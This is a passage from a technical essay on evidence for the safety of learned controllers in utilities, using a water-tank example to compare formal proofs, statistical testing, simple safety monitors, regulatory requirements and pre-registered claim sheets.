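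MacSurfer reports energy savings under direct control of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, though these figures may not use the same baseline as the earlier 40%. Energy savings, however large, can't establish an upper bound on the probability of overheating. To support such a bound, Google would have to publish how long the system was in control and how often a temperature or pressure crossed its limit. The safety checks also rely on learned predictions, so they are not proofs like the one for the tank's filter.

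The case may not be an example of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as one without a public primary source that confirms it. The survey instead cites live experiments from 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the learned controller recommended set points to the existing controllers and handed control back when it had no safe action. It describes these as field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. In September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) still found that evidence from deployments lagged behind the algorithms.

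### Monitoring and the quality of records

Evidence from the plant can become outdated. A monitor like Fulton and Platzer's, which compares each hour's change in level with the model, can warn the utility when demand leaves the range the proof assumes, but a statistical claim can fail even while demand stays inside that range.

Suppose hourly demand shifts from being spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 m to being spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5 m. Every hourly value is still within the model's range, but the crude controller now fails on about 3% of days, so its 99% claim is false. The weekly average would reveal the change because it would rise from 0.30 to 0.35 m, and that rise is more than five times the average's usual random variation.

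Records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. Fidelity is how much detail the operating records contain. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and some records show that it failed without showing which of the two happened.

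An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how many correct decisions a monitor must make to give 95% confidence. Whether the record includes the type of failure makes no difference while the monitor has not failed, but after one failure it can greatly change the number required. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the record includes the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as if the record omits it.

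More evidence is needed with the detailed records because they can rule out the possibility that a failure was only a false alarm. Suppose an assessor believes that a good monitor almost never misses a danger, though it may raise false alarms. A failure of unknown type could be a false alarm, but a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor's prior evidence allows for a good monitor that never misses a danger, one missed danger reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

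These numbers depend on extreme reliability targets and assumed prior beliefs, so they don't apply to a tank, but the advice about records does. A utility should log whether the tank level was too low or too high, which version of the controller was running and whether the filter intervened. It also has to judge what would have happened without the filter, because a safe level afterwards doesn't show that the filter was needed. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods without significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

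### What regulators ask for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in critical digital infrastructure. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, however, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not needed for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A learned controller that runs a pump may therefore or may not count as a safety component.

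Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after its release. They must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. The Act therefore requires test evidence and documentation, but not a mathematical proof. For infrastructure, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

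In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid, reliable and able to fail safely, document how far results apply beyond the conditions of development, and monitor the system in use. It too calls for test evidence and documentation, and allows a proof but does not require one. Neither text sets a maximum failure probability for a tank or a power grid, so a project has to choose and justify its own.

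## Is a proof stronger evidence than testing, and can the two be combined?

The crude tank controller would probably pass a test of 100 runs, even though eleven hours of maximum demand push the level below its limit, because random tests almost never produce such a day. A proof has to cover every permitted day, including that one. It is therefore stronger evidence than any number of runs without a failure, as long as its assumptions hold, but those assumptions may be wrong.

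### Free of faults, or rarely failing?

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, distinguish a program that contains no faults, which they call perfect, from one that fails rarely. For safety, only faults that can cause a dangerous failure count. Proofs, inspections and careful development are evidence of perfection, while test runs are evidence of a low failure rate. The probability that a program gets through T uses without failing combines the two:

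P(no failure in T uses) = P(perfect) + P(faulty) × (1 − θ)ᵀ,

where θ is the probability that a faulty program fails in any one use.

The first term does not depend on T. If engineers have good grounds for being 90% sure that a program is perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, whether it runs for a day or 50 years. If they know only that it fails rarely, the chance of a failure grows the longer it runs. The table shows how likely a program that is certainly faulty is to run for its whole lifetime without failing. Three rows come from Bertolino and Strigini, and the tank row applies the same formula to 20 years of daily runs.

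| System | Uses in its lifetime | 1 in 1,000 uses fails | 1 in 10 million fails | 1 in a billion fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Water tank | 7,300 | 0.07% | 99.93% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system, whole fleet | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

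A test of 2,995 clean runs supports a failure rate of at most one day in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the tank would almost certainly break a limit at some point in 20 years. It would take about 208,000 clean runs to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the tank has a 90% chance of staying within its limits for that long. A simulator that needs a second per run could finish them in two and a half days, but the real plant, at one run per day, would need almost 570 years.

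Perfection is a plausible claim only for some programs. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a short, thoroughly checked program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. Another is a program formally proved never to fail in one particular way. The tank's safety filter is a good candidate because it only compares a pump setting with two bounds. A large neural network is a good candidate only if a verifier can handle it.

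It is much harder to say whether the probability of perfection is 90% or 99%. The natural evidence would be a record of how often similar proofs have turned out wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects this information, so the figure is mostly a matter of judgement.

Testing is still useful when there is strong evidence that a program is perfect. Engineers who are 99% sure that a program is perfect still know nothing about how often it would fail if it isn't. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test would have revealed the defect.

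### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees, and that tests alone cannot supply them. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
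- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

For the tank, these are the level equation with its demand range, the limits of 1 and 5 m, and a program that bounds the network's output.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures and conditions change after deployment. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The bridges show the value of theory, but engineers did not need a formal proof for each one.

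"Guaranteed" here covers both a proof that a system always meets its specification and a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The proven 0.4% bound for the crude tank controller would therefore qualify.

Critics doubt that such guarantees can establish much about the real world. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that they will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

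*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about models, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The tank model likewise gives a range for demand, not a forecast. This answers the objection that models are too simple. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies, because someone has to show that demand never exceeds 0.5 m, and plant records can only make that likely. In case the model is wrong, the paper proposes monitoring the plant and switching to a more cautious controller when the data contradict the model.

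Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. But a short period is enough if a backup controller can always recover the plant at the end of it. The tank's filter, which checks only one hour ahead, relies on this.

The reply also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's objection that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". It concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, but recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids. Much of the dispute is therefore about AI systems far more general than a pump controller. Engineers can also make proofs easier by choosing simpler designs, and a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified.

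The results in papers that claim verification is impossible in principle don't rule out a proof for a plant with fixed limits. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a system can't be safe and trusted and also match human ability at everything, but a pump controller doesn't have to match human ability at everything. The theorem in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) only rules out proving that a case is both safe and highly complex, and it is the complexity that can't be proven. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no verifier can certify every safe case once the cases are complex enough. A program can still verify that every level in a long list lies between 1 and 5 m, however irregular the list is.

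### A correct program with the wrong specification

In practice, engineers may also prove the wrong thing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 1997 incident on American Airlines Flight 903. A monitor on the Airbus A300 was supposed to detect faults in a data bus. Its designers had assumed that a roll rate above 40 degrees per second was physically implausible and must come from faulty data. The aircraft then stalled and did roll that fast. The monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

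The monitor met its specification, so a correct proof of that would not have prevented the incident. The tank could have the same problem if its lower limit of 1 m were too low to keep air out of the outlet pipe. A filter could then never let the level fall below the limit, and the pipe would still draw in air.

The proof can also be wrong. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, treats both the proving software and the formal specification as sources of doubt. A proof can therefore raise the probability that software is perfect, but cannot make perfection certain.

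### What 1% of doubt costs

Suppose engineers have verified the tank's filter and are 99% confident that the probability of a violation is below 0.0001 per day. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows why it would be a mistake to use 0.0001 in all later calculations.

Let y be the claimed bound on the pfd (the probability of failure on demand), and x the probability that the claim is false. For the tank, each day counts as one demand. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then at most

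(1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, this is 0.010099, or about 1.01%. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, so even if the engineers claimed a pfd of zero with the same confidence, the result would still be 1%.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to check reasoning they had met during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The protection software originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. Some seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat the weaker figure of 10⁻³ as certain. By the formula, this works only if they have at least 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. With 99% confidence, the worst-case pfd is about ten times higher than 10⁻³.

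The worst case is extremely pessimistic because it assumes that, if the claim is false, the tank breaks a limit every day. A few days without a violation make that assumption very unlikely. After 100 independent days without one, the worst-case probability of a violation on the next day falls from 1.01% to about 0.014%. Modest testing can therefore remove most of the risk added by doubt about a proof.

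But simulated days do not change the 1% if the engineers doubt the simulator's own demand range. The 100 days would then have to come from the real plant.

### A learned controller with a simple monitor

Engineers can also limit the damage from a wrong proof by using the proven component as a second line of defence. Sizewell B has a software-based protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut the reactor down.

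Normally, engineers can't just multiply the failure probabilities of two such channels. Suppose two learned tank controllers each fail on 1% of days. If both fail only in heatwaves, they fail on the same days, so the pair fails on 1% of days instead of 0.01%. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication is valid when one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

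1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever today's demand is. Learning that B is imperfect therefore doesn't change the probability that A fails today, and the two probabilities multiply:

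P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

For the tank, A is a learned controller that, on its own, would break a limit on 1% of days. B is a monitor that hands control to a backup controller in time, with a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one day in 10,000. The 1% for B must also cover faults in the backup controller and in the switch to it.

Most likely, the monitor is perfect and the tank never breaks a limit. But there is a 1% chance that the monitor is flawed, and the tank could then break a limit three or four times a year. The utility should therefore not expect one violation every 10,000 days. If 100 towns install the same monitor, they will probably all be safe or all be at risk.

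The two figures need different evidence. Tests can support p_A, as long as they run the learned controller without the monitor, because the controller may have learned to depend on it during training. Proof and inspection support p_B. Any fault found in the final checks makes p_B equal to 1, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel.

In practice, engineers know neither probability exactly. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. But with 15% doubt, the formula of Bishop and colleagues gives a worst-case failure probability of 15%.

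### When multiplication fails

The argument breaks down if one cause can defeat both channels. The usual cause is a shared part, such as a sensor. If the learned controller and the monitor read the same level sensor, and it sticks at 3 m, the monitor sees nothing wrong while the tank empties. Littlewood and Rushby add a term M for failures of this kind:

system failure rate ≤ M + (failure rate of A) × p_B.

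If a stuck sensor causes a violation on one day in 2,000, M is 0.0005 and the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006. Making the monitor more reliable would barely lower the bound, but giving it a separate sensor would help.

A shared model has the same effect. Suppose the project trained the controller and verified the monitor on the assumption that demand never exceeds 0.5 m, and there is a 1% chance that this is wrong. If C is the probability of such a common fault, and both channels then fail for certain, the bound becomes

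C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099.

This is the 1.01% from the previous calculation. The second channel does not protect against a mistake that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible value of C for a well-designed system with two separate channels. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the system's pfd is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of that comes from C. Their figure is a judgement about highly assured systems, so a utility would need its own reasons for using it.

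The monitor must also check for the right hazard and be able to act on it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had failed to pass its commands to the fuel pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer used its signal only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier.

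For the tank with the slow pump, the monitor has to act at the edge of the invariant set, because an alarm at 1 m would come too late.

False alarms need their own limit because a monitor adds a new way for the system to fail. In the tank, a false alarm only hands control to the backup controller, which may use more electricity. On Flight 903, a false alarm left the pilots without their instruments. The more harm a false alarm can do, the stronger the evidence must be that the monitor won't raise one.

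### A paper that keeps the two claims apart

In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), Clement, Farsang and colleagues use a proof for safety and a statistical test for performance. Model predictive control uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first, then plans again. This takes a lot of computing, so they train a neural network to propose the plans. In their tests, a decision took less than 0.5 milliseconds, compared with an average of 12 to 35 milliseconds for a conventional solver.

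A predictive filter checks each proposed plan in the model. It accepts a plan that respects every limit, ends in a safe terminal set and scores at most slightly worse than the stored backup. Otherwise, it follows the backup, which continues the last selected plan.

They prove that the limits hold at every step for any neural network, however badly trained, provided that the plant behaves exactly like the model, the terminal set has the required properties and a safe plan exists at the start. The theorem contains no probabilities and doesn't depend on any test runs.

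A separate result concerns how often the controller uses the network's plans. Each test episode gives a share between 0 and 1, so the pass-or-fail bound for clean runs doesn't apply. Clement and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average share is no lower than

observed average − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 3,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.5 percentage points. For a simulated robot arm, the controller uses at least 94.3% of the network's plans on average, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to starting states drawn the same way as those in the test.

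One of their experiments shows how independent the two claims are. The arm's controller used only 4.4% of the network's plans under a stricter rule that rejected any plan that scored worse than the backup on the control objective. It used 97.1% under the looser rule, and the proof of safety holds in both cases.

Clement and colleagues describe their guarantees for two of the four test systems, a quadcopter and a chain of masses, as conditional because they checked the terminal set only at sampled points. They also tested the arm's network without the filter on noisy measurements, and state that these results do not extend the guarantee to uncertain measurements.

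## How should a project choose safety claims that it can test in a simulator?

A project should write down its safety claims, and the results that would refute them, before it tests the controller. A team that tests first can always find some claim that its results support. The work has five steps:

1. List every limit and the harm from crossing it.
2. Choose the support for each limit: code that makes a violation impossible, a proof, or a measured violation rate. Anything that does no harm is a preference.
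3. Write each claim in full, with its limit, model or plant, conditions, strength and duration.
4. Name a result that would refute it.
5. Fix the test before anyone sees a result.

### List the limits and the harm

If the water level in the tank falls below 1 m, air can enter the outlet pipe and the fire brigade may run short of water. The tank overflows if the level rises above 5 m. A sudden change in the pump rate can send a pressure surge through the pipes and burst one, whereas high electricity use only costs money.

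Published guidance for grid operators also starts from consequences. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* introduces a self-assessment that helps operators choose uses of AI partly by what could go wrong. The last of the five steps in the laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) is to choose safeguards based on that analysis. An operator can also stop after the first phase, which covers the opportunities and risks. Stopping makes sense if the potential harm requires a failure rate too low for any available proof or test to support.

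A safety claim should be stricter when breaking it would do more harm. Suppose a day with the tank below 1 m costs the utility €3,000 in tanker deliveries and pipe flushing, and the learned controller saves about €4 of electricity a day. If the controller lets the tank fall below 1 m on 1% of days, the expected damage is €30 a day, far more than the saving. At 0.1% it is €3, so the utility needs a claim that this happens on at most 0.1% of days. This arithmetic only works for harm that the utility can pay for. If people could be injured, it has to choose a target on other grounds.

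*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle. A hazard study found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. The resulting requirement is that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". A vehicle that makes three visits of ten steps each could meet this wording, even though it spends 30 steps in unsafe zones.

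Another of their requirements rules out hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This probably means that at most 10% of missions may end in a collision, but it could also mean a 10% chance of avoiding one. A testable version would be: "The vehicle hits the obstacle during at most 10% of simulated missions with randomly drawn starting positions." If 29 such missions run without a collision, that is enough to support the claim with 95% confidence.

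### Choose the support for each limit

How a project should handle a safety limit usually depends on what can cause a violation and how large the plant is. If the controller alone determines whether the limit holds, as with the pump's range, a line of code can enforce it. If the limit also depends on a disturbance with known bounds, and the plant is small enough to compute an invariant set, the project can try to prove that the limit holds. If the bounds are unknown or the plant is too large, the project has to measure how often the plant violates the limit.

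Pan and colleagues' transmission task contains several of these cases. The controller can send a command to switch off a generator, but the environment overrides any command that would violate the generator's minimum running time. Line overloads and reserve shortfalls depend on demand, so the benchmark measures them. Operating cost is a preference and goes into the reward. Because the override is part of the simulator, a utility that installed only the trained controller would not have it.

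A single safety limit can need both a proof and a measured failure rate. For the tank, a proof covers demand up to 0.5 m an hour, and the project has to measure the failure rate in the simulator for any higher demand.

A project cannot test a safety limit if its simulator cannot show a violation. The tank equation contains no pressures, so no number of runs can support a claim that pipes won't burst. The project can still claim that the pump rate never changes by more than 0.1 m an hour. The claim sheet should list whether that is slow enough for the pipes as an open question, to be settled using a different model or by asking the pump's manufacturer.

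### A claim sheet for the tank

The tank has the slow pump. A safety filter checks the network's commands against the invariant set, which is the table of safe levels for each pump setting.

The utility also needs a demand model that includes demand above 0.5 m. In this example, hourly demand is normally drawn independently and uniformly from 0.1 to 0.5 m. On one day in 50, a fire raises it to 0.7 m for three consecutive hours, starting at a random time. A tank near 3 m has ample water for this. But if the network has let the level fall to 1.2 m by delaying pumping until electricity is cheap, even a pump at full rate cannot prevent a drop to 0.9 m. The violation rate therefore depends on how the network runs the pump as well as on the filter.

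| | Pump commands | Level, ordinary demand | Level, with fires | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0 to 0.6 m; change of at most 0.1 m an hour | 1 to 5 m | 1 to 5 m | None |
| Model or plant | Control software | Tank equation, slow pump | Tank equation, slow pump | Tank equation, recorded prices |
| Conditions | Any network output | Demand of 0.1 to 0.5 m; start in the invariant set | Start at 2.5 to 3.5 m with the pump at 0.3 m; random demand with fires | Same as for fires |
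| Strength | Always | Always | At most 0.1% of runs, 95% confidence | Average saving |
| Duration | Every command | Every hour, without end | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Support | Code | Proof, then a search for violations | Random runs | Random runs |
| Refuting result | One command outside the limits | One violation | A violation in 10 or more of 4,742 runs | A clearly lower average in a new test |

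The code clips every pump command to the allowed range. That range depends on the last setting, which the code has to store, so the tests should include restarts. If the software loses a stored setting of 0.5 m and defaults to off, it will allow only 0 to 0.1 m, and the pump rate will drop by at least 0.4 m at once. The filter should also evaluate only settings that the pump can reach. If the clipping code ever changes a command that has passed the filter, the filter or the clipping code has a bug.

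The proof about the level in ordinary demand covers every permitted demand sequence, so random simulator runs add little evidence. The project should instead search for a counterexample, starting at the edges of the invariant set. Maximum demand can lower the level from 2.0 m to exactly 1.0 m with the pump off, and the level can rise from 4.0 m to exactly 5.0 m when demand is at its minimum and the pump runs at full rate.

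A tiny rounding error at either end of the safe range would count as a violation. To prevent this, the filter can raise every lowest safe level by 1 cm and lower every highest safe level by 1 cm. The smaller set is still invariant, so the level stays between 1.01 and 4.99 m.

The project should also check that its search can find a violation when there is one. For this test, it can replace the correct filter with the flawed one-step filter described earlier, which can let the tank level fall from 2.1 m to below 1 m within three hours. If the search misses this violation, then finding none with the correct filter is only weak evidence that the correct filter is safe.

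If the search does find a violation with the correct filter, something is wrong, and the engineers can find out what by recalculating the run by hand:

- If a demand was outside 0.1 to 0.5 m, or the start was outside the invariant set, the run doesn't meet the claim's conditions and refutes nothing.
- If the simulator's levels differ from those of the tank equation, the simulator is wrong.
- If the filter passed a setting that the table of safe levels rules out, the code is wrong.
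- If all of these are in order, the proof is wrong.

The utility can compare the electricity costs of the learned controller and the existing one on the same simulated days. If the learned controller saves an average of €4.10 a day over 500 days, with a standard deviation of €6, the 95% interval for the average daily saving is about €3.57 to €4.63. These runs must include the filter, because its corrections can increase electricity costs.

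If a controller passes its safety test, the project should measure its performance in a separate set of runs, as Vincent and colleagues suggest. A controller is more likely to pass when the test happens to contain few difficult days. Those days may also have been cheaper, so reusing the same runs could make the controller's operating costs look too low.

### How many runs does the fire test need?

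The shortest test of the 0.1% claim is 2,995 runs without a violation. A controller with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% passes it 5% of the time. But many good controllers fail it too. If the true rate is q, the chance of passing is

(1 − q)²⁹⁹⁵.

A controller with q = 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. At q = 0.01%, the chance is 74%. For a 90% chance, q must be about 28 times lower than the permitted rate.

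A test's power is the chance that a good controller passes it. A project can increase power by allowing some violations and adding enough runs that bad controllers are no more likely to pass.

| Runs with a violation allowed | Total runs | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% | Passes if 0.05% | Passes if 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
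| 17 | about 25,500 | 5% | 90% | over 99% |

Vincent and colleagues plot how often a controller would pass tests of 10 to 500 runs. Under the rule they used for the walking robot, which had to succeed in at least 70% of runs, a controller that succeeds in 80% of runs would pass a 10-run test only 38% of the time and a 100-run test 91% of the time.

To choose a row, a project needs a rough idea of the controller's true violation rate, which it can get from development runs. Suppose 2 of 20,000 development runs had a violation. The estimated rate is then 0.01%, and a test of 4,742 runs looks sufficient, but two violations are weak evidence and the true rate could easily be 0.03%. At that rate, the controller would pass the 4,742-run test only 58% of the time and the 7,752-run test 79% of the time. The estimate may also be too low if engineers adjusted the controller to do well in the development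 runs.

The longest test the project has time to run is usually the best choice. With the one-equation tank, 25,500 runs take only seconds. In a detailed network simulator that takes ten seconds per run, 4,742 runs take 13 hours and 25,500 take three days. The claim sheet uses 4,742 runs because a real project could finish that many overnight.

The test supports the claim if there is at most one violation. It refutes the claim if there are ten or more, because a controller that met the 0.1% limit would produce that many in less than 5% of tests. If there are two to nine, the claim may be true or false, so the project can't make it.

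### Using the proof to shorten the fire test

According to the level proof, no violation can happen on a day without a fire. Since only 2% of days have one,

P(violation) = 0.02 × P(violation on a day with a fire).

To show that this is at most 0.1%, the project only has to show that at most 5% of fire days end in a violation. That takes 59 violation-free runs with a fire in each, instead of 2,995 ordinary runs. With 2,995 violation-free fire days, the bound would fall to 0.002%.

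However, the fire claim then depends on the level proof and on the code that implements the filter. If someone finds a violation in ordinary demand, both claims fail. The long test supports the fire claim even if the proof is wrong. The tank's simulator is fast enough for the utility to run both tests. If a simulator takes an hour per run, 59 runs may be the only realistic option.

### Fix the test before seeing the results

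Imrie and colleagues require three plans before training starts. The developers get a training plan and a plan for their own tests. An independent team writes a third plan, for verifying the finished controller.

For the tank, the verification plan would contain the claim sheet, the number of runs, the number of violations allowed and the rule for counting crashed runs. The safest rule is to count each crashed run as a violation. The project can register the plan by giving a dated copy to someone outside the team, such as an auditor or the utility's safety department.

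Pan and colleagues store similar information in a file for each benchmark task. The file for the transmission task lists the test dates, random seeds, number of test days and permitted violation rates. This is a good format for a test plan, except that the seeds for a safety test have to stay secret until the test is over. Benchmark seeds are published so that other researchers can repeat the results.

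A simulator generates the same "random" days whenever it starts from the same seed, so developers who know the seed can train the controller on the days that will be used to test it. The project should therefore freeze the network, the filter and the simulator, and record a digital fingerprint of each file, before the independent team draws the seed. If the test uses recorded days, that team has to keep them away from the developers from the start.

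A project should fix its stopping rule before testing starts. Suppose it plans to pass a controller that completes 2,995 runs without a violation, but it sees one and decides to extend the test to 4,742 runs, allowing no more violations. Either test alone would pass a controller with a 0.1% violation rate 5% of the time, but using the second as a fallback raises that to 7.6%.

The project can plan a two-stage test in advance, giving each stage half of the permitted error. The controller passes if the first 3,688 runs have no violations. If they have exactly one, the test continues to about 5,570 runs in total, and the controller passes if there are no more violations. The project can stop early without harm once the controller can no longer pass, but finishing the runs gives a better estimate of its violation rate.

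When a controller fails, engineers can study the bad runs and add them to the training data. The retrained version needs a new seed and a count that starts from zero, because those runs are no longer secret. A project that expects to test up to three versions should also divide the 5% error by three, which raises the clean-run test from 2,995 runs to 4,093 per version.

A change to the system may affect only some of the claims. If the project retrains the network, it has to start the fire test and the electricity comparison again. The limits on pump commands and the level proof hold for any network, so for those the project only needs to repeat the search as a check on the code. If a new pump takes longer to change speed, the invariant set is wrong even if the network is the same, so the project has to recompute the set and redo everything that depends on it.

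### A claim sheet for feeder voltages

The example is the 141-bus feeder of Pan and colleagues, a line that distributes electricity to homes and businesses, with batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads. The voltage at every bus should stay between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit. No proof is available, so tests are the only evidence that any limit other than the device ratings will hold.

On the benchmark's ordinary test days, voltages stay within this band even when the devices do nothing. The controllers trained with fixed penalties had no violations on those days, which shows that they did no harm but not that they can correct a bad voltage. Each was tested on only 30 such days. If the days are independent, this supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of days with a violation.

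The results for a narrower band are more informative. Pan and colleagues counted every voltage outside 0.96 to 1.04 as a violation, and found violations in 10% of half-hours with these controllers and 18% without control. The controllers help, but voltages still often come within 0.02 of the real limit. The highest voltage in any test was 1.00, even with twice the solar capacity, so the tests provide no evidence on whether the controllers can keep voltages below the upper limit.

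A claim sheet for the feeder should make up for these gaps:

| Claim | Test | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Device commands stay within the ratings | Code limits every command | One command outside the ratings |
| On at least 99% of ordinary days, all buses stay within 0.94 to 1.06 for all 48 half-hours | At most one bad day in 473 | 10 or more bad days in 473 |
| The same on days with 15% more demand | A separate 473 days | 10 or more bad days in 473 |
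| The same on sunny days with low demand | A separate 473 days, chosen so that voltages exceed 1.06 without control | 10 or more bad days in 473 |
| Losses are lower than without control | Average over new ordinary days | No reduction in a new test |

Each claim about voltage has 95% confidence. If the project wants 95% confidence that all three are true, it has to divide the permitted error among them, as with several controllers. It should also run each test without control first. If every day passes without control, the test is too easy to show what the controller contributes.

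The number of different days in the data limits testing more than computing time does. The benchmark can simulate about 414,000 half-hours of this feeder per second on one graphics card, so 473 days take a fraction of a second. But the test data for the transmission task, for example, cover only the 90 days from January to March 2026. Rerunning a day with the same controller and starting state gives the same result, because the simulator is deterministic once the day's data are fixed.

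Ninety days without a failure support a bound of 3.3% at best, and only for winter. To claim 1%, the project needs more records or a statistical model that generates new days. If it uses such a model, it must state on the sheet that the claim is about generated days.

### What to report with the result

A pass or fail leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. Suppose the tank passes its fire test with one violation in 4,742 runs. The report should also give:

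- **Filter interventions.** The filter changed 2,276 of 113,808 commands, or 2%. If it had changed 40%, the filter would be doing much of the controller's work, and the electricity savings might depend on it too. The rate is also useful later, because a rise during operation can be an early sign that demand has changed.
- **Solver failures.** The filter found no safe setting in 31 hours, all during or after fires. In those hours it used the best setting it could reach, and the guarantee did not apply. A single such hour on a day without a fire would refute the level proof or the code, even if the level stayed within its limits. For a filter that solves an optimisation problem, this count should include timeouts and every step in which the solver relaxed a limit.
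- **The worst margin.** In the bad run, the level fell to 0.93 m. The lowest level in any other run was 1.02 m. A tank that came within 2 cm of a second violation deserves a closer look, although it passed.
- **Excluded runs and earlier attempts.** The report should give the number of crashes, all earlier tests of this or previous versions, and any departure from the plan.

A standard format for power companies is in development. In *SAFERai.power*, the Electric Power Research Institute describes its project to create a risk file for each important use of AI, with test results, operating conditions, incidents and the events that should trigger a new assessment. The institute aims to release the full toolkit in 2028. T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including several grid operators and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

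EPRI wants separate evidence from the supplier of an AI system and the utility that uses it. In the tank example, both are needed because the supplier can prove that its filter works for demands of 0.1 to 0.5 m an hour, but only the utility can check whether its town's demand stays within that range.

### Wording that the evidence supports

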